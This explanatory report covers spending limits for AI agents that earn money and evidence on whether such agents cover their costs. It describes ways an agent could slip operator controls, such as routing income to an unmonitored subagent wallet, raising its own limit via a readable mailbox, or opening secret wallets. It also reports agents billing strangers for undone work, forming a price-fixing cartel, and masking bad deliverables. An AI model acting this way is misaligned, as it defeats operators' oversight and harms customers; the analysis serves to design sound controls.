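On this view, an operator can still hold an agent to a $100 spending limit after it starts earning, as long as the limit applies to the total the agent has paid out rather than to its remaining balance. Every payment also has to go through a metered channel, which is an account or service where the operator can see, count and stop the agent's spending.

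No single author seems to have set out the whole view. Its parts come from separate proposals, most of which are about secure payments rather than self-funding agents.

The central piece is a limit on gross spending. *APEX* (2026), a system that lets agents pay for web services, enforces one each day. Before approving a payment, the software adds up what the agent has already spent that day and checks that

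spent today + new payment ≤ daily budget.

The agent's income doesn't appear in this formula. *AESP* applies the same kind of check to daily, weekly and monthly totals, and counts money the agent has reserved for payments it hasn't made yet.

Other proposals restrict when an agent can pay, what it can buy and who holds the money. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for proving what an agent may do, gives permissions an expiry date. Xu suggests in *The Agent Economy* that a wallet could let an agent buy computing but not human labour. Qu and colleagues describe a shared wallet from which the developer can withdraw the money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) comes closest to combining these restrictions. It argues that holding a wallet's key shouldn't give an agent unlimited power to spend, and that agent wallets should support spending caps, time limits, approved payees, emergency revocation and human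 approval.

### Which limits income defeats

| Limit | Does income defeat it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid balance | Yes, if the agent can add its earnings | Each dollar earned allows another dollar of spending |
| Net-loss limit | Yes | An agent that covers its costs may never reach it |
| Gross limit per week | No | It caps the rate of spending, though not the total |
| Lifetime gross limit | No | The agent stops at a fixed total |
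| Quota on computing or on the number of copies | Only if the agent can buy more elsewhere | The operator can count only what runs on its own accounts and machines |
| Approved payees | No | The list restricts where money goes, though not how much |
| Income paid to the operator | No, if customers pay the right account | The agent has no earnings to spend |
| Expiring credentials | No | Access ends on a fixed date unless somebody renews it |

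A net-loss limit stops an agent once its spending exceeds its earnings by a set amount. A balance already does this, because an agent that starts with $100 and can't borrow runs out when it has spent $100 more than it has earned. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes wallets like this on the TON blockchain. The agent controls everything in its own wallet and can't touch the owner's main one, so TON tells owners they risk only what they deposit. That may satisfy an operator worried about losing money, but it doesn't limit how much the agent does, because the agent can also spend any income that reaches its wallet.

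A weekly gross limit has no end date, so an agent limited to $50 a week can spend $2,600 in a year. If the count restarts on a fixed day, such as Monday, the agent can also spend $50 late on Sunday and another $50 the next morning. A rolling limit, which counts spending over the seven days before each payment, prevents this. Adding an expiry date caps the total. An agent with a rolling limit of $50 a week and a credential that expires after four weeks can spend at most $200, even if nobody keeps a lifetime count.

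If each copy of an agent gets its own limit of $50 a week, ten copies can spend $500, and the total rises with every copy added. The operator can cap the total by limiting the number of copies or by applying one shared limit to all of them.

A quota on computing works alongside a limit on money. *Concordat* (2026), software for running agents that hand work to one another, counts tokens, tool calls and dollars, and stops a run when it reaches any limit set on them. It counts tokens automatically and shortens the model's next reply to fit the number remaining. It has no data on what each model costs, so the application has to report the dollar amounts. If a developer forgets to set this up, the dollar limit never takes effect.

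An expiry date works regardless of how much money the agent has, but a spending ceiling in the same credential may not cap the agent's total spending. In AIP, an agent can give another agent permission to spend up to 50 cents on a task. The software that checks the permission doesn't add up repeated spending, and AIP leaves that to the program that runs the agents. If that program doesn't keep a total, an agent could use the permission 200 times and spend $100.

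How much a list of approved payees restricts an agent depends on what the payees sell. If an agent can pay only its model provider, it can't rent a server for a copy of itself. If the list includes a marketplace with thousands of sellers, the agent can buy almost anything.

### An agent that earns $80 a week

Suppose an agent starts with $100, earns $80 a week and spends as much as its limit allows. Under a balance limit, it can spend the $100 once and $80 a week indefinitely. Under a $50 weekly gross limit, it can spend $50 a week indefinitely, and it saves the other $30. Under a $100 lifetime gross limit, it must stop after spending $100, whatever it earns. If it spends $50 a week, it reaches that limit in two weeks, with $160 left that it can't use.

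| Limit | Most the agent can spend in a year | Money left over |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | $4,260 | $0 |
| $50 a week, gross | $2,600 | $1,660 |
| $100 in total, gross | $100 | $160, if it stops after two weeks |

The $1,660 does no harm while the weekly limit works. But if a software bug or a careless change removes the limit, the agent can spend the full $1,660 at once. An operator therefore has a reason to move surplus money out of the agent's wallet even when a gross limit is in force.

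Suppose the agent passes the paid work to a subagent, and customers pay into a wallet that only the subagent controls and the operator's software can't monitor. The parent agent no longer has income, so it spends its $100 and stops. The subagent spends $80 a week, or $4,160 in a year.

Together they spend $4,260, which any of the three limits allows. This is the same total the balance limit allowed with only one agent, so a single uncounted wallet has made both gross limits useless.

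A list of approved payees fails too, because the operator's wallet enforces it and the subagent pays from a different wallet. A token quota or an expiry date on the operator's account credentials still works while the subagent makes its model calls through that account, but not once it can buy them elsewhere with its own money. A limit on the number of copies works only while the copies need the operator's machines.

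### Crediting income to the operator

The example suggests a rule for groups of agents: credit income to the operator or to the top-level budget, never to the subagent that earned it. The subagent can still do paid work and ask for more money, but its earnings don't automatically increase what it can spend. If all income goes to the operator and every payment goes through a metered channel, then

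total spent ≤ B + credit the operator issues,

where B is the starting budget. The last term replaces the total earned in the formula for a balance, and only the operator can raise it.

Crediting income to the top-level budget gives weaker protection. If the parent can spend the income immediately, the group is again limited only by its balance and can spend $80 a week indefinitely. But the money is at least in an account that the operator can see, so a gross limit on that account covers the whole group. In the example, a $50 weekly limit would hold the parent and subagent to a combined $50 a week.

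Software that divides a budget can enforce part of this rule. Concordat, like *AESP*, takes a subagent's allowance out of its parent's budget. It also prevents a subagent from having unlimited use of anything that is limited for its parent. An earlier version of Concordat accepted negative allowances, so a parent with $100 could give a subagent minus $50 and end up with $150. This bug worked much like unauthorised income, and the next version fixed it.

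Khan's budgeting tool also stops a parent agent from spending money it has already handed to a subagent. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that would use the same budget twice. This guarantee applies only to budgets inside the program, so it doesn't cover earnings that a subagent holds in an outside wallet.

At least one commercial platform can collect agents' earnings automatically. ampersend's *Configuration* describes a setting called auto-collect, for which the operator chooses a trigger and a reserve. If the trigger is $150 and the reserve is $60, the platform moves $90 to the operator's main account when the agent's wallet reaches $150. This works only for wallets the platform manages, so a subagent that gives customers a different address still keeps the money.

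### How agent wallets cap spending

*SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, describes the two main ways a blockchain wallet can limit an agent. The owner can grant the agent an allowance, which lets it move up to a set amount of a token out of the owner's wallet. Or the agent's wallet can be a program that checks each payment against rules, such as a cap on cumulative spending. A fixed allowance works like a lifetime gross limit on the owner's money, since the agent's own income doesn't refill it.

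Circle, which issues the dollar-pegged token USDC, caps how much an agent wallet can send. The default limit is 100 USDC a month. The operator can set other caps per payment, day, week and month, and income doesn't raise any of them. To confirm a change, the operator enters a one-time code that Circle emails to the address linked to the agent's session. If the agent can read that mailbox, it may be able to raise its own limit.

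Circle checks only requests that go through it. When an agent grants another address an allowance, Circle immediately counts the full amount against the limit. But a new policy doesn't cancel allowances the agent granted earlier, and whoever holds one can still draw on it without Circle checking.

Cobo's *Pact policies and completion conditions* describes a limit very close to a lifetime gross limit with an expiry date. Cobo, a wallet provider, gives an agent authority through a "pact" that ends after a set amount of spending, a number of payments or a period of time, whichever comes first. A $100 pact would stop the agent in the example once it had spent $100, even if its wallet held thousands. The agent can then submit a new pact, which the owner has to approve.

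The owner does have to set this up properly. Until the owner links the wallet to Cobo's app, Cobo treats the agent as the owner and its pacts take effect automatically, so the agent sets its own limits. Cobo also allows payments in tokens it has no price for without checking them against the dollar limit. An agent that earns an obscure token could therefore send it without using up its dollar budget, unless the pact restricts which tokens it can send or how many.

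Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes spending caps for each payment and each session in a wallet that can also trade tokens and sell services to other agents. A session cap limits total spending only if the agent can't start another session. In a more restrictive product, Coinbase doesn't let the agent change its limits, add funds or send money to arbitrary addresses. The agent can pay only for services that use x402, a payment standard for software.

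### Automatic top-ups at model providers

Model providers often sell prepaid credit, which can limit an agent better than a wallet does because the agent's customers can't normally pay into the operator's account with the provider. If the operator buys $100 of credit and leaves automatic top-ups off, the agent can spend only $100 with that provider, however much it earns, unless it can buy more credit itself.

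With automatic top-ups on, the $100 balance no longer limits spending. When it falls to a chosen minimum, Anthropic's auto-reload charges the customer to bring the balance back up to a target. An agent on such an account can spend far more than the original balance without earning anything.

OpenAI lets customers cap the amount that automatic recharges add each month, but warns that the cap does not limit usage. If an account holds $300 of credit and has a recharge limit of $100, an agent can use $400 that month. It can use more if somebody buys credit by hand, because manual purchases don't count towards the recharge limit.

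A separate limit on spending does cap usage. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes hard limits on projects. Once a project reaches its limit, further requests fail. An organization-wide limit covers all projects, so subagents can't get around it by splitting work across them. Anthropic's *Set Spend Limit* and Mistral's *Usage limits* also describe caps on workspaces, which are subdivisions of an organization's account. All of these limits reset each month, so a $100 limit allows $1,200 a year. OpenAI also notes that spending can slightly exceed a limit because the cutoff takes time to work, and that anyone with the right permission can raise the limit. The operator shouldn't give the agent that permission.

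Wallets and company accounts can have automatic top-ups too. ampersend can refill an agent's wallet from the operator's main account, up to the daily spending limit. With a daily limit of $20, the agent can spend $600 in 30 days, unless the operator also sets a lower monthly limit. Spendesk, which provides company spending accounts, can top up a US customer's account by bank transfer whenever the balance drops below a minimum. An agent that pays from such an account can keep spending after the original balance is gone.

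### Agents that open their own wallets

All of these caps apply to accounts the operator knows about. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels distinguish between agents whose developers give them access to cryptocurrency and agents that learn to use it on their own. They suggest controls for both as topics for research, but don't test them.

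For agents with access, they suggest limits on how much cryptocurrency the agent can receive and spend. They also suggest wallets that need a signature from a human or a more trusted agent, reversible transactions, and kill switches for the programs that agents put on a blockchain. The signature requirement fits the crediting rule well. If a wallet needs signatures from both the agent and the operator, customers can pay into it directly, but the agent can't spend the income until the operator signs.

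A developer can't cap a wallet that the agent has opened in secret. Marino and Juels therefore want every agent tested before release to see whether it can learn to use cryptocurrency, even if the developer doesn't plan to give it access. They also suggest that wallet companies and exchanges watch for signs that an agent made a transaction. When a transaction looks unusual, platforms that can freeze funds could ask for evidence of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan in a mobile app.

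They want these controls to apply only to agents, because other cryptocurrency users might reject the controls. But they also argue that pseudonymous accounts make it hard to tell agents from people. The controls would then work mainly on agents whose operators identify them as agents, and those operators can already cap their agents' wallets.

### What strict limits cost

A gross limit can stop an honest business that has very little money at risk. Suppose an agent buys $90 of stock every Monday and sells it for $100 by Friday. It needs only $90 of working capital and makes $520 a year, but it spends a gross total of $4,680 a year. A $100 lifetime limit stops it after the first week. Raising the limit to $4,680 keeps the business going for a year but lets the agent spend 52 times what the business needs at any one moment. A $90 weekly limit fits better, though the agent has to ask for an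 increase if demand doubles.

Taking away an agent's surplus also makes it more likely to go broke. The ruin formula assumes that an agent can keep adding to its balance. If the operator takes everything above a fixed reserve, the agent will eventually have a run of losses long enough to empty its wallet. If the daily surplus averages $1 with a standard deviation of $20, a reserve of $100 lasts a month or two on average, and a reserve of $500 lasts about five years. The operator can refill the wallet, but has to decide whether the agent was unlucky or is no longer profitable.

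Human approval takes time. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Coinbase complained that agents are "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point." Coinbase has an interest in saying this because it sells wallets that let agents avoid the wait, but the burden is real when payments are small. Xu gives the example of an agent paying $0.001 for a single model call. If a person paid $30 an hour takes 30 seconds to check each payment, checking a thousand of them, worth $1 in total, takes more than eight hours and costs $250.

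An operator can save most of this effort by reviewing only large payments. Cobo can hold a payment above a chosen amount until the owner approves it. A $100 threshold alone wouldn't catch an agent that split a $1,000 purchase into twenty payments of $50, so the operator also needs a cap on total spending.

The remaining approvals are useful only if somebody reads the requests. Marino and Juels want researchers to study how agents might deceive people into rubber-stamping their requests. Even without deception, an operator who sees dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. If the owner approves a new $100 pact every week, the lifetime limit becomes a weekly limit.

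## Whether agents earn more than they cost through work and trading

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The best agent so far, which used Anthropic's Fable 5, completed 15.8 percent of the projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also reports 8.3 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best agent completed 2.5 percent when the test came out in October 2025. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the 15.8 percent figure is probably out of date.

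That is a sixfold rise in less than a year, but nobody paid these agents, and the score doesn't subtract their running costs. An agent funds itself only if its income from completed jobs covers the cost of all its jobs, including the ones it fails.

### What the freelance test measures

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including 3D animation, architecture, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60.

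The agent gets the client's brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Three people then compare it with what the professional delivered, and a majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. In the first round, the evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the agents' deliveries, incomplete work in 35.7 percent and corrupt or otherwise unusable files in 17.6 percent. One delivery could have several faults. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

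Mazeika and colleagues also report "dollars earned", which is what the original clients paid for the projects an agent completed acceptably. Manus, which scored highest in the first round, "earned" $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. It completed 2.5 percent of the projects but 1.2 percent of the work by value, because it mostly succeeded on cheaper projects. All the other agents in that round showed the same pattern.

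The test is easier than real freelancing. The agent doesn't have to find a client, win the job against other bidders, work out what the client wants or chase a late payment. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client and work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that several tests of this kind use tasks so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean an agent could do the whole job.

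The Center for AI Safety also gave each of the newer agents a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and, when the work needed it, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for changes. This improved the results, but a self-funding agent would have to pay for the processor and the second agent's model calls.

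### The break-even for one job

Suppose a job pays V dollars, the agent has a probability p of delivering acceptable work, and the platform takes a fraction f of the payment. If the client pays nothing for unacceptable work, the agent breaks even on average when

p × V × (1 − f) ≥ c,

where c is the cost of one attempt. For a $200 project with a 10 percent platform fee and a 2.5 percent chance of success, the left side is 0.025 × $200 × 0.9 = $4.50. An attempt therefore has to cost less than $4.50.

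The table shows the same calculation for other success rates. The last column gives the maximum the testers allowed each agent to spend on a project.

| Success rate | Most an attempt can cost on a $200 job | Spending cap in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Manus) | $4.50 | $30 |
| 6.25% (GPT-5.5) | $11.25 | $50 |
| 8.33% (Opus 4.8) | $15.00 | $50 |
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | $28.44 | $150 |
| 20% (hypothetical) | $36.00 | |

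The $30 cap comes from the test's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the others come from the Center for AI Safety. The Center chose its caps so that most projects would finish below them, so the agents may have spent much less. But an agent that spent the whole $150 on each $200 job would need to succeed 83 percent of the time to break even, and one that spent $50 would need to succeed 28 percent of the time. Fable 5 has the best success rate but also needs the highest cap, because its tokens cost more. A cheaper model that succeeds half as often could be closer to making a profit.

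Larger jobs can justify spending more per attempt. At the average price of $632.60, an agent with a 15.8 percent success rate could spend about $90 per attempt and break even after a 10 percent fee, if it succeeded as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. The Center for AI Safety found that newer agents' success rate doesn't fall on projects that take people longer, which is encouraging for an agent that bids on big projects. But the 2025 agents did worse on expensive projects. Manus earned $1,720, or roughly $7 per project attempted and about $6.50 after the fee.

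An agent can also choose its work. If it took only audio and logo jobs at $50 each and completed 60 percent of them, it could spend up to $27 per attempt. Those jobs probably offer the best chance of an early profit. But once a model does a job reliably, the client can use the same model directly and pay only for the tokens. Other agents will also bid on the easy jobs, and the prices in the test are what clients paid people. An agent is most likely to stay profitable on work that models can do but clients can't easily get from them, such as jobs that require many steps and several programs.

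### What bad deliveries do to an account

So far a failed job has cost the agent only the price of the attempt. On a real platform, an unhappy client can also leave a bad review or report the seller. If each rejected delivery costs D dollars in lost future work, the condition becomes

p × V × (1 − f) − (1 − p) × D ≥ c.

An agent that succeeds on 2.5 percent of its attempts delivers 39 bad jobs for every good one. If each bad job costs it just $5 in future work, it loses about 38 cents per attempt even when its computing is free. At a 15.8 percent success rate, the same $5 penalty lowers the most it can spend on an attempt without losing money from $28.44 to $24.23, and a $34 penalty would leave it nothing to spend.

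Suppose instead that the platform closes an account after three rejected deliveries. The average number of accepted jobs before that happens is 3p / (1 − p). With $200 jobs and a 10 percent fee, an account would earn about $14 in total, before computing costs, at a 2.5 percent success rate, $101 at 15.8 percent and $2,160 at 80 percent. A seller also has to build a record before clients trust it. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had done an average of 89 earlier jobs.

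The agent could try to protect its account by checking its work and delivering only what passes. This requires a good judge, but AI judges still accept too much bad work. The Center for AI Safety built a judge and tuned it on older models, after which it accepted their work about as often as people did. But it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25 percent for human evaluators. Even if that included every good delivery, nearly two-thirds of the work it accepted would be bad. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a room although its 3D model was malformed, which a judge could catch only by opening the 3D file.

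Better checking would protect the account from bad reviews, but the agent would still pay for the failed attempts and have to tell most of its clients that it couldn't do the work after all.

### Agents that ran real businesses

In two tests in late 2026, agents had to find their own customers, and none of them made a profit.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, published the more recent test in December. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts, debit cards, payment processing, web hosting and email, and then allowed no human help. The agents couldn't contact strangers to find customers. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and sell something that a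 customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

All 15 businesses lost money. Astra made no sales but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, mostly because it spent very little. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that only Fable had revenue, $698 in total, and that its businesses lost an average of $203 each. This fits the results on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page, which include five businesses that made 11 sales and lost $1,013 in total, or $203 each on average. If those losses are costs minus revenue, Fable earned back about 41 cents for each dollar it spent. The worst of the five, which sold same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

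The true losses may be larger. Astra spent $65 per business on advertising, which leaves $24 of its average loss for everything else. That seems too little to cover more than three days of model calls, unless Astra was idle most of the time.

Seventy-seven hours is also a very short time to judge a business. A new shop pays for its website and advertising first, and repeat customers come later, if at all. Most human founders would lose money in their first three days too. The test is good evidence that these agents can't earn money quickly from nothing, but weaker evidence about what they could do in six months. They might run out of money before then, because at the rate they were losing it, $1,000 would last a Fable business about 16 days and an Astra business about 36.

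Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) is more useful on costs because it includes model calls. Seven models each received $300, an unrestricted Mac mini and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had earned nothing and had spent about $360 on real-world purchases and $2,800 (roughly $400 per agent) on model calls. The agents started with only $2,100 in total, so Bottleneck Labs must have paid for at least some of the model calls separately.

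Most agents chose to sleep for most of the test. One agent, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Sleeping costs little and may be sensible when there is nothing to do, but an agent with no customers needs to find some. Another agent billed strangers for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.

If these agents had each sold as much as the average Fable business in Andon Labs' test, about $140, they would still have lost more than $250 each after paying for model calls. At $400 per three days, an agent has to take in about $133 a day to cover model calls alone. Cheaper models would lower that figure a lot.

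### Shops and vending machines

Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs ran, gives a longer record. In its first phase, from 13 March to 17 April 2025, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes the shop as a spare fridge, some trays and an iPad for orders. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, but it couldn't deal with suppliers directly, so the researchers placed its orders.

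Claudius, an AI agent that ran a shop at Anthropic, lost money. Staff persuaded it to stock tungsten cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid. The losses were partly due to the set-up, which gave Claudius no system for looking up what an item had cost. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run such a shop.

The second phase used newer models and gave Claudius better tools. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* reports that Claudius did much better once it had to follow checklists and look up costs before quoting a price. Customers paid more and waited longer, but its promises became realistic. The researchers also added a second agent as chief executive, which cut discounts by 80 percent and halved the number of free items but tripled refunds. The improvement from checklists suggests that some of the early losses came from missing procedures, which an operator can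 easily add, rather than from the model's limits.

Another AI-run vending machine started at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 with $1,000. It failed after the AI bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The journalists were testing the machine, so they were more hostile than most shops' customers.

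Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the later results at Anthropic much more favourably. In June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better after a year. He has seen the results first-hand, but his company builds agent-run businesses, and a conference remark is much weaker evidence than audited accounts.

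Even a profitable office vending machine wouldn't prove that the agent running it can support itself. Anthropic provided the premises and a building full of curious customers, and people still have to do the physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents make all the business decisions and Andon Labs' staff help with ordering and restocking for a fee. Charging a fee is the right way to count that labour, as long as it covers the cost of the staff's time.

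The costs are much higher at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The rent comes to about $250 a day. If half of each sale is left after paying for the goods, Luna has to sell about $500 worth a day to cover the rent, and more to cover wages and model calls.

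Luna also gets a lot of help. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), people at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits, and the company employs the two shop workers and guarantees their pay. The founders told Luna to make a profit but don't expect the shop to make much money. The project is a reasonable way to find out what an agent gets wrong as a manager (Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day), but with this much support it can't show whether an agent could cover its own costs.

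Agents do far better in simulations. Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, has an agent run a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent has to handle stock, prices, daily fees, unreliable suppliers and refund requests. Its score is its balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to the research group Epoch AI. Futurism reports that by February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was turning $500 into just over $8,000, and Gemini 3 Pro was turning it into just under $5,500.

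Opus made about $7,500 in simulated profit, or $20.50 a day. A real agent with the same sales would have to use that profit to cover any costs the simulation leaves out, and it would lose money if its computing cost the $24 a day mentioned earlier. The simulation still shows that models can now keep a business in order over a very long run, which Claudius couldn't do in its first month, but it provides little evidence about whether real people will buy things. In a version with competing machines, Opus also formed a price-fixing cartel, so a high balance may not have been earned honestly.

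### Trading, prediction markets and bug bounties

A trading agent doesn't need clients or a reputation, so it can start work on its first day. Qu and colleagues list trading among the ways an agent might fund itself and cite several experiments with trading agents, but they don't give profit figures for any of them. In contests such as Alpha Arena, AI models compete by trading real money. This avoids the main weakness of simulated trading, which is that a strategy can look good on past prices just because someone chose it after seeing those prices, but the results of short contests are mostly luck.

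Suppose six models with no skill trade for two weeks, and each model's daily result varies by about 3 percent around the return from holding the same assets. After 14 days, the typical gap between a model's result and holding is 3% × √14, or about 11 percent. If the six results are independent, the winner will on average finish about 14 percent ahead of holding. A model with a small real advantage could easily finish last.

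A model's returns have to be compared with those from just holding the assets, because even an unskilled trader can profit in a rising market. If the assets rose by 20 percent and the model made 15 percent, it would have done better by holding them. Fees can also cancel out a real advantage. If each purchase or sale costs 0.05 percent and the agent trades its whole balance ten times a day, fees take about 7 percent of its money in two weeks, on top of the cost of the model calls behind those 140 decisions.

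Trading profits also depend on how much money the agent starts with. An agent that costs $5 a day and has $100 must make 5 percent a day to break even. Even at 1 percent a day after fees, which would be extraordinary, it would need $500. With $36,500 in an account paying 5 percent annual interest, it would cover its costs without trading. A small budget therefore limits a trading agent much more than a freelancing agent, which gets the same $200 for a job whether its account holds $20 or $20,000.

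In prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, an agent's profit also depends on how much it can bet. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, the agent correctly estimates the event's probability at 55 percent, and the research costs $2. A $100 bet buys 200 contracts with an expected profit of 5 cents each, or $10 in total, which leaves $8 after paying for the research. A $10 bet has an expected profit of only $1, which doesn't cover the research. An agent with little money can't solve this by betting everything it has each time, because it will soon lose a bet and have nothing left. A large bet also moves the price, which limits how much an agent with plenty of money can make from one good forecast.

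Bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws, are more like freelance work because the agent needs skill more than capital. The job formula applies, but the payments are rare and large. Suppose a bounty pays $5,000, each attempt costs $40 and 1 percent of attempts succeed. Each attempt earns $50 on average, so the agent should make a profit. But an agent that starts with $100 can afford only two attempts, and 98 percent of such agents will find nothing before their money runs out. With $10,000 it could make 250 attempts, and the chance of finding nothing would fall to about 8 percent. Many agents using the same model would also tend to find the same flaws, and companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so few of the agents' reports would earn anything.

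A good bug-hunting agent is probably harder to limit with a budget than a trading agent. It can turn a small budget into thousands of dollars in one payment, whereas an honest trader has to build up a small balance slowly. An operator checking whether a budget still limits an agent should therefore consider the largest single payment the agent might receive as well as its average income.

### Small successes that owners report

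*I gave my AI agent $50*, a March 2026 post on the forum Indie Hackers, describes a much more successful agent called Earendel, whose owner challenged it to earn enough to buy its own computer. Earendel wrote, designed and sold collections of prompts for AI models, and built a website with a running total of its income. In seven days it made $880.30 from 26 paid sales, enough for a Mac mini.

The post describes the owner's work in unusual detail. He set up the agent's systems, passed the tests that websites use to keep out bots, uploaded files, approved its posts on X and accepted or rejected its ideas. He also promoted the project on Reddit, where one post got more than 200,000 views. The post gives no figure for the cost of this work or of the model calls. If he spent 20 hours on the project at $30 an hour, his labour alone would have cost $600.

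Earendel's customers were paying for a story about an AI buying a computer. It had two products, one free and one priced at $12, and after five days it had made only a little over $25. Then a few people paid far more than they had to, including a buyer in Brazil who paid $185, and the average for all paid sales was about $34. The owner says that storytelling brought in the customers, and that people were "voting for the experiment, not just buying a PDF." Other agents could tell the same story, but it would probably stop selling once many of them had told it.

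Readers also see mostly the successes. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who each give an agent $50, 990 of the agents earn nothing and the other ten earn $880 each. The ten owners write about it, and most of the others don't. Someone who reads the ten posts would think that agents multiply their money, even though the whole group spent $50,000 to earn $8,800.

Qu and colleagues cite another case, in which an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about ten cents a post, so the agent made a profit only if each post cost less than that to write and publish. A cheap model writing short posts could do this. But such income depends on a platform continuing to pay for huge numbers of machine-written articles, which it has little reason to do.

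A company that sells agents can do well even if the agents earn less than they cost. Polsia, for example, sells a service whose agents build companies for its customers. When an interviewer from The Next New Thing suggested that few of these companies make big money, Polsia's founder replied that fewer than 10 percent of shops on Shopify, a platform for online stores, are profitable. He may be right, and new businesses are hard for anyone to make profitable. But when customers pay for an agent in the hope of future profits, their payments show demand for agents but not whether the agents earn more than they cost.

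### What a decisive test would measure

Qu and colleagues complain that few tests measure an agent's revenue and its running costs together. Measuring both would be a big improvement and isn't technically hard. A tester could give an agent a starting sum, make it pay all its costs from that sum and its own income, and check whether it is still running months later.

The accounts would have to include every cost in the general break-even formula, with model calls at the normal price, plus refunds, any taxes due and human work. A tester could log the time people spend passing identity checks, opening accounts or fixing the agent's mistakes, and charge the agent a normal wage for it. The test would have to last long enough for customers to complain and ask for refunds, because an agent can look profitable on the day it collects payment for bad work.

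Customers shouldn't know they are part of an experiment, or some will buy out of curiosity and others will try to trick the agent into giving things away. But they may have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI. The tester could let the agent disclose this without mentioning the experiment, and could ban publicity until the experiment ends.

Testing a single agent can't reliably show whether agents earn more than they cost. Suppose an agent has an average surplus of $1 a day with a standard deviation of $20, as in the earlier ruin example. After 180 days it will be $180 ahead on average, but with a standard deviation of about $268, so it may well show a loss. With 30 independent agents and enough cash to keep them all running, the standard deviation of their average result would be only about $49, and a true surplus of $180 would be easy to detect. The tester should announce all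 30 agents in advance and publish every result, including those of agents that went broke in the first week.

For an operator setting a budget, how many of the 30 agents could cover their own costs, and what kind of work they were doing, is more useful than the average, which would show whether self-funding agents are a good business.

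## What the publicized cases of crypto-funded AI agents show

In October 2024, news sites began calling a chatbot named Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire. Strangers had sent tokens to a wallet in its name, and the price of the tokens had gone up. The bot hadn't sold any work or made any trades.

### How Truth Terminal got its money

*The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) describes how a developer named Andy Ayrey trained an open-weight Llama model on his conversations with a version of Anthropic's Claude. He connected the model to an X account, where it posted jokes and promoted a made-up religion based on a crude internet image. The bot had a few dozen followers at first, according to the reporter Burt Helm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it in the summer of 2024, and Andreessen's posts drew attention to it.

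In July, Andreessen sent the bot $50,000 in Bitcoin. Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* reports that the bot said it would use the money to pay for its computing, upgrade itself and hire humans to help.

The bot had also talked about launching a token, but it never did. In October an unknown person created one called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, named after the bot's religion. GOAT is a memecoin, a crypto token that gives holders no claim on earnings and whose price depends on the attention it gets. An X user asked the bot for a wallet address so that people could send it some GOAT, and the bot posted one. By 15 October the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT worth about $635,000, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), and other tokens brought the total to about $656,000.

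Reports from the following days give very different figures, mostly because the price was changing quickly. The newsletter amistrongeryet valued the GOAT at about $300,000 when all GOAT tokens together were worth $150 million. The crypto news site Unchained later counted $1.4 million in GOAT and $8 million in other tokens.

| When | What was counted | Quoted value |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2024 (amistrongeryet) | GOAT | $300,000 |
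| 15 October (Arkham) | GOAT | $635,000 |
| 20 October (Lazar) | GOAT, at $0.52 each | $1 million |
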